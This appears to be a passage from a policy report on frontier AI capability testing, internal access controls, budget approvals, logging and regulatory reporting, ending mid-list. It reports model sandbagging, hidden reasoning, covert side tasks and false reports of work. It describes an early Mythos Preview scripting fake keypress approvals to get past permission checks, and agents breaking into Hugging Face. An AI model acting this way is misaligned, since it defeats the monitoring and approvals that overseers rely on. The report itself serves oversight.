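Work with no answer key, such as choosing a research direction, is even harder to test, although automated AI research depends on it. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included some tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's staff scored. The staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable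 Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models are improving, though. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. There are too few tasks of this kind to show how fast models are improving. METR tested public models, so a company can't assume its best internal model has the same weakness.

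### How success grows with the budget

Until late 2025, testers had a decent reason to keep token budgets small, because most models got stuck early and mainly repeated their mistakes when given more tokens. In March 2026 AISI and Irregular, the company whose hacking exercises later went wrong at Anthropic and Google, reported that this had changed. They had given models from November 2025 and earlier much larger budgets than usual on their private hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a roughly logarithmic pattern, in which each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models solved around 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones.

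At the 50-million-token limit, these runs cost AISI about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Limiting hacking tests to one or two million tokens therefore saves very little money.

AISI researchers then looked at other fields in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five public benchmarks. Each model did ten runs of every task, and in half of them it received feedback after each answer on whether it was correct. It could submit up to 999 answers per run. When its working memory filled up, it summarised the earlier steps and continued. The table compares the largest budget that testers typically use with the study's own limit.

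| Benchmark | Typical top budget (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
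| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3, on the benchmark's own scale |

The gains on the two software benchmarks look small mainly because testers already run them with large budgets. But raising the budget for HealthBench more than 600-fold had almost no effect. AISI attributes such weak gains to models having no way to check their work, such as by running code. The mathematics result needs some caution because it rests on 12 problems, some of which the newer models may have seen in training. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied greatly between models.

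McFadyen and colleagues calculate whether a model's success rate has levelled off as its token budget grows. They subtract the success rate at half the highest budget from the rate at the full budget, then divide by log₁₀(2), about 0.30, to get the gain per tenfold increase in budget. If a model solves 40% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million, the slope is 3 / 0.30, or ten percentage points per tenfold increase. They treat a slope below one point as nearly flat. On AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models they tested still had slopes above one point at 50 million tokens, so even the high scores were only lower limits on what the models could do.

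A curve can also stay at zero and then jump. One AISI exercise, The Last Ones, is a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it on fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who had stopped at ten million and counted only completed attacks would have seen only zeros and had no reason to expect a change. AISI also records how many of the attack's 32 steps a model completes, which gives some warning.

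Nearly all these measurements come from agents working alone. OpenAI got its most impressive results with teams of hundreds or thousands of agents, but there is no comparable public curve for teams that large. A company that runs such teams will have to measure them itself.

### What repeated tries add

A common way to spend more is to let the model try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

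1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 2% of tries (p = 0.02) and gets 100 tries (k = 100), the chance that every try fails is 0.98^100, or about 0.13, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. At $10 a try, a user who spends $1,000 can more or less count on an ability that looks negligible in a single try.

A short test can miss such an ability altogether. Ten tries at 2% each would produce nothing but failures 82% of the time.

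The formula is too optimistic for most real work because the tries are correlated, since they come from the same model with the same training, instructions and tools. If the model misunderstands the problem, or the test computer lacks a required program, all hundred tries may fail for the same reason. McFadyen and colleagues saw something similar within single runs. On three of the benchmarks, 92% to 100% of the runs that never reached a solution ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer. Separate runs are more independent than repeated answers within one run, but they are not fully independent.

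Differences between tasks matter too. In each row of this table, the average chance of success in one try is 2%.

| How the 2% average arises | Tasks solved at least once in 100 tries |
|---|---|
| Every task has a 2% chance | 87% |
| Half the tasks have a 4% chance, the rest none | 49% |
| One task in ten has a 20% chance, the rest none | 10% |

A tester who knows only the average can't tell these cases apart. To distinguish them, the tester has to run each task many times and report results task by task.

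The formula also counts a success whenever at least one try is correct, even if no one can tell which. This isn't a problem for a computer-checked proof or an attack on a test server, because the user can see which tries worked. But suppose the user relies on a checker that accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 tries at p = 0.02, it will accept about two correct answers and five wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right less than a third of the time.

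In the AISI study, extra attempts on Humanity's Last Exam added 25.2 percentage points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it wasn't. Even the lower figure is generous, because a question counted as solved if any of the answers was correct. The problem is clearest on HealthBench, where McFadyen and colleagues raised the success rate from 50% to 78% by splitting the same budget among ten separate runs instead of using one long run. To get that benefit, a user would need to know which of the ten answers the doctors who wrote the scoring rules would prefer.

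Testers should check a model's attempts the same way the company's staff would. If staff can try an exploit on a copy of the target, the test should allow that too. If staff would have to judge research plans by eye, a score based on the best of 100 plans overstates the model's usefulness to them, because they may not be able to tell which plan is best. The number of attempts a model can make also depends on the consequences of failure. A model searching for a proof can fail repeatedly and keep trying, but one trying to slip a flaw past human reviewers might be caught on the third attempt.

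Running a model several times isn't always the best use of a computing budget. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run on the same total budget. A company that tests only one of the two methods may miss the better one.

Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. It is high when the budget is too small for anything to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that will fail anyway. The lowest point is a good estimate of what an ability costs to use, but it isn't the right place to stop a safety test, because the hardest tasks may be solvable only at much larger budgets.

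### When one task costs $100,000

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. HAWK is a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge, and experts had already reviewed it for two years. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

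At the HAWK price, each task would cost $100,000, some 10,000 times what AISI paid for an average hacking run. Ten tasks would cost $1 million and a set of 200 would cost $20 million. A million dollars is a lot to spend on a test, but a frontier developer can afford it. OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes came to about $6 million at public prices. Ten tasks would also take 25 days if run one after another, or two and a half days if the company can spare the chips to run them side by side.

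A test of ten tasks can show that a model can do something dangerous, because a single genuine success proves it can do that task with the computing budget it was given. That may be enough reason for a company to tighten its safeguards.

A sample of ten is much worse at showing that something is rare. If the model fails all ten tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could still be as high as 26% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). If it failed 200 out of 200, the limit would be 1.5%. Ten tasks also can't show whether a new version is better than an old one unless the difference is huge. If one version succeeds on three tasks and the other on six, the difference could easily be luck.

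The HAWK figures come from one project, and Anthropic published them because the project worked. If failed projects were included, the average per attempt might be higher or lower, but the average per success would certainly be higher. A researcher was also involved, so testing the model alone might understate what the two could do together.

Testers learn more from expensive runs if they use them to check a forecast made from cheaper ones. Suppose a model solves 30% of 200 tasks at $10 per task, 40% at $100 and 50% at $1,000. These runs cost $222,000 altogether. The success rate rises ten points with each tenfold increase in spending, so the forecast for $100,000 per task is 70%. The testers then pick ten tasks at random from the 100 that the model failed at $1,000, and run each at $100,000. If the forecast is right, the model should solve 40 of the 100 at that budget, so about four of the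 ten.

If the forecast is right, the model has less than a 1% chance of solving none of the tasks and about a 5% chance of solving seven or more. If it solves none, the forecast is probably wrong, and the company can be a little less concerned because the curve has flattened. If it solves seven or more, the forecast was probably too low. Four successes would fit the forecast well but leave a wide 95% interval, from 12% to 74% of the failed tasks, which puts the overall success rate at $100,000 between 56% and 87%.

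Without large-budget runs to check it, a trend line extended to 100 times the largest tested budget is close to a guess. The line must flatten eventually, since no model can solve more than 100% of the tasks, and it may flatten much sooner. It may also steepen if the larger budget lets the model finish long tasks it used to abandon halfway. AISI lists whether small-budget runs can predict large-budget ones as an open question, and is working on methods to do so.

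### Stating the uncertainty

Testers often sum up a model by its time horizon, a measure METR popularized. It is the length of task, measured by how long the work takes a human, at which the model succeeds half the time. Faisal reports that METR's November update put recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with the figure doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

A model's time horizon is an attractive measure because anyone can understand it, but it is much less precise than it sounds. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to a shortage of very long tasks and to the fact that the human times for many of them were guesses. The model had also solved most of METR's tasks.

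The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to include the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error of plausible size in the human times would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 up or down, so the trend is better evidence than any single model's position on it.

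Equal steps on the time-horizon scale don't mean equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the models. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

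A model's time horizon depends on its token budget. AISI uses a stricter version of the horizon that requires 80% success. For the strongest models on its hacking tasks, this horizon rose from roughly two hours to 14 when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Among models released over the previous year, the upward trend in horizons was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A company that had tested only at the smaller budget would have underestimated both how capable its models were and how fast they were improving.

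For a safety decision, a short description of how the model performs at different budgets is more useful than a single number. In the example above, the testers could write that the model solves half the tasks at $1,000 and probably between 56% and 87% at $100,000, and that they don't know how it would perform at higher budgets. The risk officer should then choose safeguards for the upper end of the range, because underestimating the model is more dangerous than overestimating it.

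### Expensive now, cheap later

A company might want to dismiss a $100,000 result because hardly anyone can afford it. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on a dispute about prices.

Ord argues that if progress comes mainly from more inference, strong performance will stay expensive, because users can't share the cost of inference as they share the cost of training. He thinks this could have a benefit, since the first AI systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people, which would give policymakers and safety researchers time to study the systems before they spread. He later argued that reinforcement learning mostly teaches models to make good use of longer outputs, so its gains bring higher inference costs every time the model is used.

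The research group Epoch AI agrees with much of this but disagrees that the cost is permanent. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models on the FrontierMath benchmark. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about five million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the same capability becomes very roughly five to ten times cheaper each year, because smaller models learn to imitate larger ones, models reason more concisely, and chips and software improve.

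The two positions are more compatible than they look. Ord is mostly concerned with the best performance at a given moment, which may well stay expensive as companies take on harder problems. Epoch AI follows a fixed level of performance over time. An overseer needs Ord's view to judge who can use an ability today and Epoch AI's to judge who will be able to use it soon.

If the trend applied to work like the attack on HAWK, the $100,000 cost would fall to between $10,000 and $20,000 after one year, between $1,000 and $4,000 after two, and $100 after three to four and a half years. An expensive result inside a company would then warn defenders that people outside it could later get similar results for much less, and give them a rough idea of how long they have to prepare.

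The forecast is less certain than the arithmetic makes it seem. Epoch AI warns that the decline may slow, since very small models may never make good agents, and that cheap models tend to look better on benchmarks than they are in practice. Nobody has measured how fast the price of a 60-hour research project falls. A lower price also helps outsiders only once a model of similar ability is on sale or somebody has stolen one. But even if the price fell only threefold a year, the project would cost less than $4,000 in three years, which is soon enough to matter for software and cryptography that people expect to use for decades.

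### How tests mislead

Elicitation means getting a model to do its best in a test. When testers do it badly, the model looks safer than it is. Elicitation can be weak because of poor tools, clumsy instructions, refusals or a small computing budget. A safety test at a fixed budget misses what the same model can do when it reasons for longer, which Caparelli Piochi calls an "evaluation staleness gap". McFadyen and colleagues used a single simple set-up throughout and describe their results as a conservative lower bound. Engineers who use a model every day will usually have a better set-up. To check its test, the company can ask a few of its most skilled users to spend a week trying to beat the official score. If they beat it easily, the test was too weak.

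Weak elicitation can also distort comparisons over time, because successive models look alike if the budget is too small for the newer one to show its advantage. According to AISI's evidence, newer models gain more from extra compute, so the error grows with each generation. An unchanged evaluation that was adequate a year ago may now be badly out of date.

Benchmarks can also overstate what models can do, because tidy tasks with clear answers are easier than most work. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite. Faisal reports that the investor Ramez Naam used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate the 80% time horizon on real work, which he put at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were more than 30 times higher. Naam's figures are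 one person's adjusted estimates and may be well off, but a gap that large is hard to explain by measurement error alone.

The risks aren't necessarily 30 times smaller, because hacking and AI engineering involve many tasks with a clear sign of success, which is where models do best. A model may fail at an ordinary office task because it didn't know what a colleague wanted, but an attacker's goal, such as getting a password, is clear. A company should be careful about treating a high benchmark score as proof that a model could run its research, or clumsiness in daily work as proof that it couldn't break into a server.

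When a model detects that its abilities are being tested, the main worry is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Testers can look for odd patterns, such as a model that fails easy tasks but solves harder ones of the same kind, or one whose score stays flat as its computing budget grows while weaker models improve. They can also train the model briefly on similar tasks. If its score then jumps, it probably had the ability already. None of these checks is conclusive, because uneven performance is also normal in models that aren't sandbagging.

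Reading a model's written reasoning used to be a good way to catch sandbagging, but it is becoming less reliable. In December 2026 AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they are better at controlling what that reasoning reveals when asked to. A transcript with no sign of sandbagging is therefore weaker evidence that the model tried its best than it was a year or two ago. It is also harder to tell why a model failed, and so whether a larger budget would have helped.

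A capability test is much better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. To argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a company needs evidence that the model's scores level off at a computing budget below the highest one in use. The tasks must be hard enough, and the company must have made a serious attempt to elicit the ability. For the strongest models, it will often lack this evidence and have to rely on limiting what the model can access.

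### When to test again

A company can use the slope of the curve to decide when to relax the rule that a project needs a new assessment before it exceeds the largest tested budget. If scores rise ten points with each tenfold increase in budget, tripling the budget should add about five points. A company might accept that for ordinary research but still enforce the exact limit for hacking or biology.

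A curve can go out of date even if the budget and the model's weights stay the same. A new way to coordinate agents may produce progress from tokens that used to be wasted, and a better automatic checker may do the same for repeated tries. If the cost of the largest tested run falls tenfold, many more employees can afford it within their normal spending limits, so the company may also have to lower those limits even if the model is no more capable.

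The model should also be retested if an employee uses it to solve a kind of problem that the curve suggested was out of reach, because that means something was wrong with the tasks, the budget or the elicitation. Staff who use the model all day will often notice this before the testers do, so they need an easy way to report it.

The retest should include tasks that the previous version solved. AISI found that newer models were better on average than their predecessors but did worse on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. If a company relies on a model to find flaws in training code, an upgraded version could be worse at that task even if its headline scores are higher.

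## Setting who may use the model inside the company, and for what

Once a company knows roughly what a new model can do at a given budget, it has to decide who may use it. The simplest option is to turn the model on in the coding tools everyone uses, but that makes several decisions at once: who may use the model, for which tasks, which systems it may access, how much they may spend running it, and whose approval they need. A company that makes these decisions separately can give engineers the model without internet access, or let one tester spend $100,000 on a task before anyone else has access to the model.

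Staff also need different kinds of access. Delaney and colleagues distinguish people who can send a model requests, people who can fine-tune it and people who can reach its weights, and want companies to count the people in each group. Nearly everyone needs only the first kind of access. Anthropic (2026) still lists non-binding plans from October 2024 on a web page about its safety framework. Under these plans, staff would have only temporary access to the weights, and would need to state a reason and get a colleague's approval. Researchers would otherwise work with tools that don't expose the weights.

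### What the companies' own rules require

Companies wrote their safety frameworks mostly with release in mind, and the safeguards for internal use often start only at a high level of capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the second version of OpenAI's framework. At "High" capability, OpenAI must have security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before deployment. At "Critical", it must also reduce the risks during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help with a known threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process without a person. So if a model could help a novice make a known pathogen, these rules would require OpenAI to protect the model from theft,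 but would not clearly require the company to limit which employees could ask for that help.

In a 2025 survey of companies about internal deployment by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, OpenAI referred to the same rule and said it had no models at the Critical level. The other answers varied. One company had no formal risk-management requirements for internal deployment, while another required the same risk-management effort as for release. One company said outside testers finished their work before broad internal use, another said they finished only certain tests by then, and a third said they finished afterwards.

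Delaney and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework includes measures for important internal uses in which a model might well escape human control. These measures are only examples, and they are meant for very capable models.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has the strictest language. It recommends that once models can automate AI research, every frontier developer should have an internal usage policy, with controls that stop staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round it. Anthropic says it can't commit to following such industry-wide recommendations alone. It does plan to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and models.

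The policy treats models as automating AI research if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. An expected doubling is enough, so a company can reach this threshold before its current models have sped up progress that much.

A rule that applies only to models at or above a certain capability level leaves a gap until testers have established a new model's level, and staff may begin using the model during that time. A risk officer therefore needs some limits that apply to every new model from the first day, and can relax them later.

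### The review of Mythos Preview

In February 2026, Anthropic held a 24-hour review before letting staff use an early version of Mythos Preview, because the model had improved so much during training. Until then, staff could use an early version of a model as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready. Anthropic describes the review in the model's system card, the document that sets out its tests and their results.

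For that day, only a small test group could use the model, and Anthropic kept it out of the tools in which it could act as an agent. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. They checked for sandbagging, replayed a week of real requests from the company's coding agents, and pressed the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys, which it refused to do. They also found that it was better than its predecessor at carrying out a hidden side task without alerting a monitor, and that it sometimes reported steps it had not taken. They recommended going ahead, and research leaders reviewed the findings before lifting the restrictions.

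The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only when many more staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic admits that it hadn't tested long sessions of independent work hard enough. A small group also can't reproduce the variety of work in a whole company, and the one-day limit led testers to focus on the most blatant failures. Anthropic still thought the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it for later models.

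A small group of testers will probably miss rare problems on any given day. Anthropic's monitoring found that versions of the model tried to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). Suppose the rate is 1 in 10,000, and 20 testers each generate 200 completions a day. They have about a one-in-three chance of seeing a case on the first day. To have a 95% chance, they need about 30,000 completions, which takes seven and a half days. Some kinds of dishonesty were rarer, at under 0.0002%. At a rate of 1 in 500,000, a 95% chance requires 1.5 million completions, which would take the 20 testers more than a year.

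These figures assume that completions are independent and that somebody notices every case, so the real requirement is higher. A long review by a few people would still miss a lot. It makes more sense to widen access in stages and treat each stage as a test.

### From a test team to the whole company

Stix and colleagues recommend tiers of access based on what people need for their work, and possibly on security clearance. They also recommend that an oversight board supervise decisions about internal use and a separate team enforce the rules day to day. The table applies the idea to an imaginary company with 2,000 staff, using illustrative numbers.

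| | Test team | Selected teams | Company-wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Tasks | Safety tests and replays of past work | Coding and research that a person checks | Most work, but no final say over code for training or safety tests |
| Systems | Isolated computers | Copies of the company's code, no internet | Each team's usual systems, never the weights |
| Inference budget | Up to $100,000 for a planned test | $1,000 per project | $10,000 per project, more with approval |
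| Who approves | Risk officer | Risk officer and the heads of research and security | The same three, once an independent reviewer has reported to the board |

The test team is the smallest group but has the largest budget, because it has to find out what the model can do on a larger budget than other staff will get.

Before a company opens the model to selected teams, its testers should have run it with spending well above $1,000 per project, including in sessions that last several days. They should have reviewed at least 30,000 completions without finding a successful attempt to reach forbidden systems. They should also have planted examples of misbehaviour and confirmed that the monitors catch most of them. If the model then gets past a restriction while a selected team is using it, and no alarm goes off, it goes back to the test team, because both the model and the monitoring are worse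 than the testers believed.

A company needs evidence from ordinary work before it extends use of the model to all staff. At 200 completions each, the 200 people in the selected teams produce 40,000 a day, so 1.5 million would take them about five and a half weeks. That is nearly as long as Anthropic used Mythos Preview before announcing it, and few companies would wait so long. After 500,000 completions, which take 12.5 days, the chance of having seen a 1-in-500,000 behaviour is about 63%. A company could reasonably accept that chance if the behaviour would do limited damage, but not if it might corrupt the training of the next model. Before company-wide use begins, staff should also have explained every serious case so far, and the security team should have practised cutting off the model's access.

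If a company finds that the model has falsified records of its own work, it should end company-wide use at once, because its earlier decisions to widen access relied partly on such records. The model should go back to the test team until staff know how extensive the falsification is. The company needn't respond the same way when monitors catch a clumsy attempt to get round a restriction, since withdrawing a model after every such attempt would leave it with no model to use. Anthropic saw attempts like that and kept the model in use.

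A single security officer on duty should be able to stop the model, but restarting it should require an explanation of what went wrong and the agreement of everyone who approved its use. OpenAI followed roughly the right order when it paused its long-running model, adding a new monitor before it restored limited access.

Approvals have to come through a channel that the model can't operate. An early version of Mythos Preview tried to launch an agent with no permission checks, but the system blocked the attempt. The model then launched an agent with the usual checks and wrote a script that simulated a keypress whenever the new agent asked a person for permission. The log would have shown an approval each time, although nobody had given one.

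### Helpful-only models

Testers need helpful-only models because they can learn very little about a model's ability from a refusal. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign, the finished model refused. The helpful-only version tried but fell well short of what an autonomous operation would need. Its failure was the reassuring result, because someone might one day find a way past the finished model's refusals.

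The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company called this inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets. But without a helpful-only version, it wouldn't have known that the model might have reached the threshold.

No stage in the table should automatically include access to helpful-only models. Each tester should be approved by name, for a stated test, with an end date. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, two companies said they gave staff helpful-only access only for a limited time and a legitimate research need. If the company can make a version that helps with biology but not hacking, a biology tester needs only that version. Executives don't need access unless they run tests themselves.

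The record for each grant of access should include:

- who asked, who approved it and for which test;
- the exact version of the model, and which safeguards are off;
- when access began and ended, and whether anyone made a copy;
- everything the tester asked and everything the model answered.

One of the two companies also said that it logged all internal use and kept the logs for at least 30 days. That is too short, because Anthropic's January break-in went unnoticed until August, and a company that deleted logs after 30 days would by then have lost its records of the break-in. A year would be a better minimum for helpful-only models. Only a few people should be able to read the logs, since they may contain dangerous answers. Testers should not be able to change them.

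A mistake at Anthropic shows why a company should control logging separately from other safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant only for internal use disabled the filters for about 50,000 outside contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The filters are separate programs that check a model's conversations, so disabling them did not give the contractors a helpful-only model. But the setting also stopped the system from recording which conversations the filters would have flagged, so somebody would have had to search the raw transcripts to find them later. Many of the firms that vetted the contractors could not have screened out even a person with basic technical training who wanted to make a known weapon.

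### Approving large budgets

Very expensive runs are rare, and they show up in the accounts even if nobody reads what the model produced. Requiring approval for large budgets is therefore a useful safeguard, though there is little published advice about it. Delaney and colleagues mention rate limits and approval by several people for sensitive operations, but don't suggest amounts.

Records of model use have to be detailed enough to show a large project run by one employee. Suppose that 2,000 employees each use $100 of inference a day and one of them spreads a $100,000 project over ten days. The company's daily total rises from $200,000 to about $210,000, which looks like normal variation. The employee's own spending rises a hundredfold, which anyone checking individual spending would easily notice.

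The obvious way to get around an approval rule is to split a project into smaller ones. If projects above $10,000 need approval, an employee can register $100,000 of work as eleven projects of about $9,100, each starting from the notes of the last. A limit of $10,000 per person in any 30 days would stretch that work to about ten months, but ten colleagues could still do it in a month, and so could one person with access to other people's accounts. The company should therefore also look for runs that share files, instructions or targets, and add up their costs.

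AI companies often run models on chips they already control. If teams don't pay for that computing, or can use spare capacity overnight for free, a huge run may never appear as spending. The risk officer should count the tokens or chip-hours used and calculate their cost at public prices.

When a run needs approval, the requester should state its purpose, who will receive the results and what would make the team stop early. The approver can release the money in parts, perhaps $10,000 first and the rest after someone outside the team has read the output. This review adds little time to a project that lasts for days, and it lets the company catch a run that has drifted from its purpose.

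However, some dangerous work is cheap. Anthropic's August run on the Riemann hypothesis would have cost around $1,550 at public prices, so nobody would have had to approve it under this rule. A similar amount spent on finding software flaws could do real harm. Budget approval works best against large projects, so the company still has to limit tasks and access for everything else.

### Limits on the company's leaders

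All these rules depend on the people at the top wanting them to work. Stix and colleagues worry that a few executives could use a capability nobody else knows about to gain power. A chief executive is well placed to do this because they can appoint the risk officer, approve the budget and tell a small team to keep quiet.

Companies certainly have private capabilities. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), describes a model that Anthropic disclosed in August and intends only for internal use. The model scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. There is no sign that anyone has misused it. Anthropic chose to disclose the model, but a company with worse intentions could have kept it secret.

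Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk report is adequate and what it means for the use of the company's models. The officer is an employee who oversees the policy and works under the chief executive, directly or nearly so. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint directors, then receive the decision. They have to approve the report only if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from competitors' models.

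Requiring several people to approve a request helps only if they are free to refuse. Three managers who all report to the person making the request are not much better than one. For the largest runs, and for any use of a helpful-only model by senior staff, at least one approver should answer to the board. Neither executives nor the engineers who maintain the systems should be able to switch off logging or delete logs.

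The board then needs its own source of information. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes auditors who report directly to the board, as they do at banks and listed companies. These auditors could check who has access to unreleased models, whether the logs are complete and whether anyone has overridden a decision. Reviews of who may decide what are fairly inexpensive and barely disturb technical work. They aren't enough on their own, because the system may not enforce a written rule on an executive's account. With the board's knowledge, an auditor could ask an executive to attempt an unapproved run and check whether the system blocks it.

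A board may still fail to act, either because the founder controls it or because its members like the advantage that a secret model gives the company. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that auditors have trouble staying independent in fast-moving, founder-led companies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

It is therefore useful if many employees know which models the company has. Anthropic promises to show its full risk reports to at least 200 employees and to let staff report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously. If an employee's report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it. The policy has no similar rule for reports about the chief executive, which is odd given its recommendations to the industry. A separate document covers the reporting channels in more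 detail, but the rule should be in the policy itself.

A determined group that controls the company, its computers and its board could probably bypass all of these measures. But the measures would still force the group to involve more people and leave more evidence, which would make its actions harder to hide.

### The cost to safety research

Safety researchers have a strong objection to these limits because they often need what the rules restrict. They study helpful-only models, examine weights and run agents for days to see what goes wrong. A product team with a deadline may well get its answer before a safety team with a request in the queue. Anthropic also learned things from wide use of Mythos Preview that its review had missed. Gomez and colleagues warn that frequent audits create friction for safety teams as well as developers.

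The delay doesn't have to be long. Anthropic's review took one day out of the six weeks before it announced the model. A week-long review would have taken a sixth of that period, which is a significant delay, but it might have caught more problems. Slow decisions on small requests are probably the bigger danger. A company can avoid most of them by approving a programme of research in advance, with a maximum budget and a list of people, and by promising to answer any other request within two working days. If the approver misses the deadline, the request should go to someone more senior rather than count as approved, since the riskiest requests may well take the longest to assess.

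The company should also tell its staff how long requests wait and how many it refuses, by team. If safety researchers wait longer than product engineers, the rules are working badly and the risk officer should change them.

Safety researchers should still be subject to containment and record-keeping. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in a test, and the models with the fewest safeguards are mostly used by testers. A company can give researchers standing approval so they don't have to wait for permission, and still log every run.

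## Reporting internal use to regulators and the public

A company that logs every run of an unreleased model has a good record of what the model does, but outsiders can't see that record. Kwon and Casper point out that once a model is on sale, regulators also hear about it from users, researchers, journalists and competitors. Those people can't use an internal model, so regulators depend much more on the company's own filings.

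### What companies have to file

Under California's SB 53, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer sets and reports to Cal OES in writing.

The copy of the law in AGORA defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. A developer can therefore leave out smaller risks, such as another intrusion on the scale of the one at Hugging Face.

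The summaries are confidential. California exempts them from public-records requests, and Cal OES may show them only to staff who need the information.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains almost the same duty. Companies will send their summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services every three months, unless the office agrees to a different schedule. In California, a company that wants to report twice a year only needs to be able to defend that schedule as reasonable.

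In both states, a developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. A large developer's report summarises its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. But a company that uses a model only internally doesn't have to publish a report for it.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, requires much more detail, but usually later. Companies that sign its safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time they place a model on the market. They can send the full report up to 15 business days late if they send an interim version at once and the office thinks they are acting in good faith. For their most capable models on the market, they normally send an update at least every six months.

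Several parts of the Model Report concern internal use. The copy of the Code on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists them:

- how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models;
- why the company considers the risks acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that argument would fail;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models, and how more advanced models may differ.

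Because of the last item, a report on a released model can give the AI Office some idea of its unreleased successor. Article 52 of the AI Act also requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the systemic-risk threshold. But that notice is about training compute, and the Commission wouldn't learn from it when staff start using the model.

### Deadlines for incidents

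California and New York share a definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four cases:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
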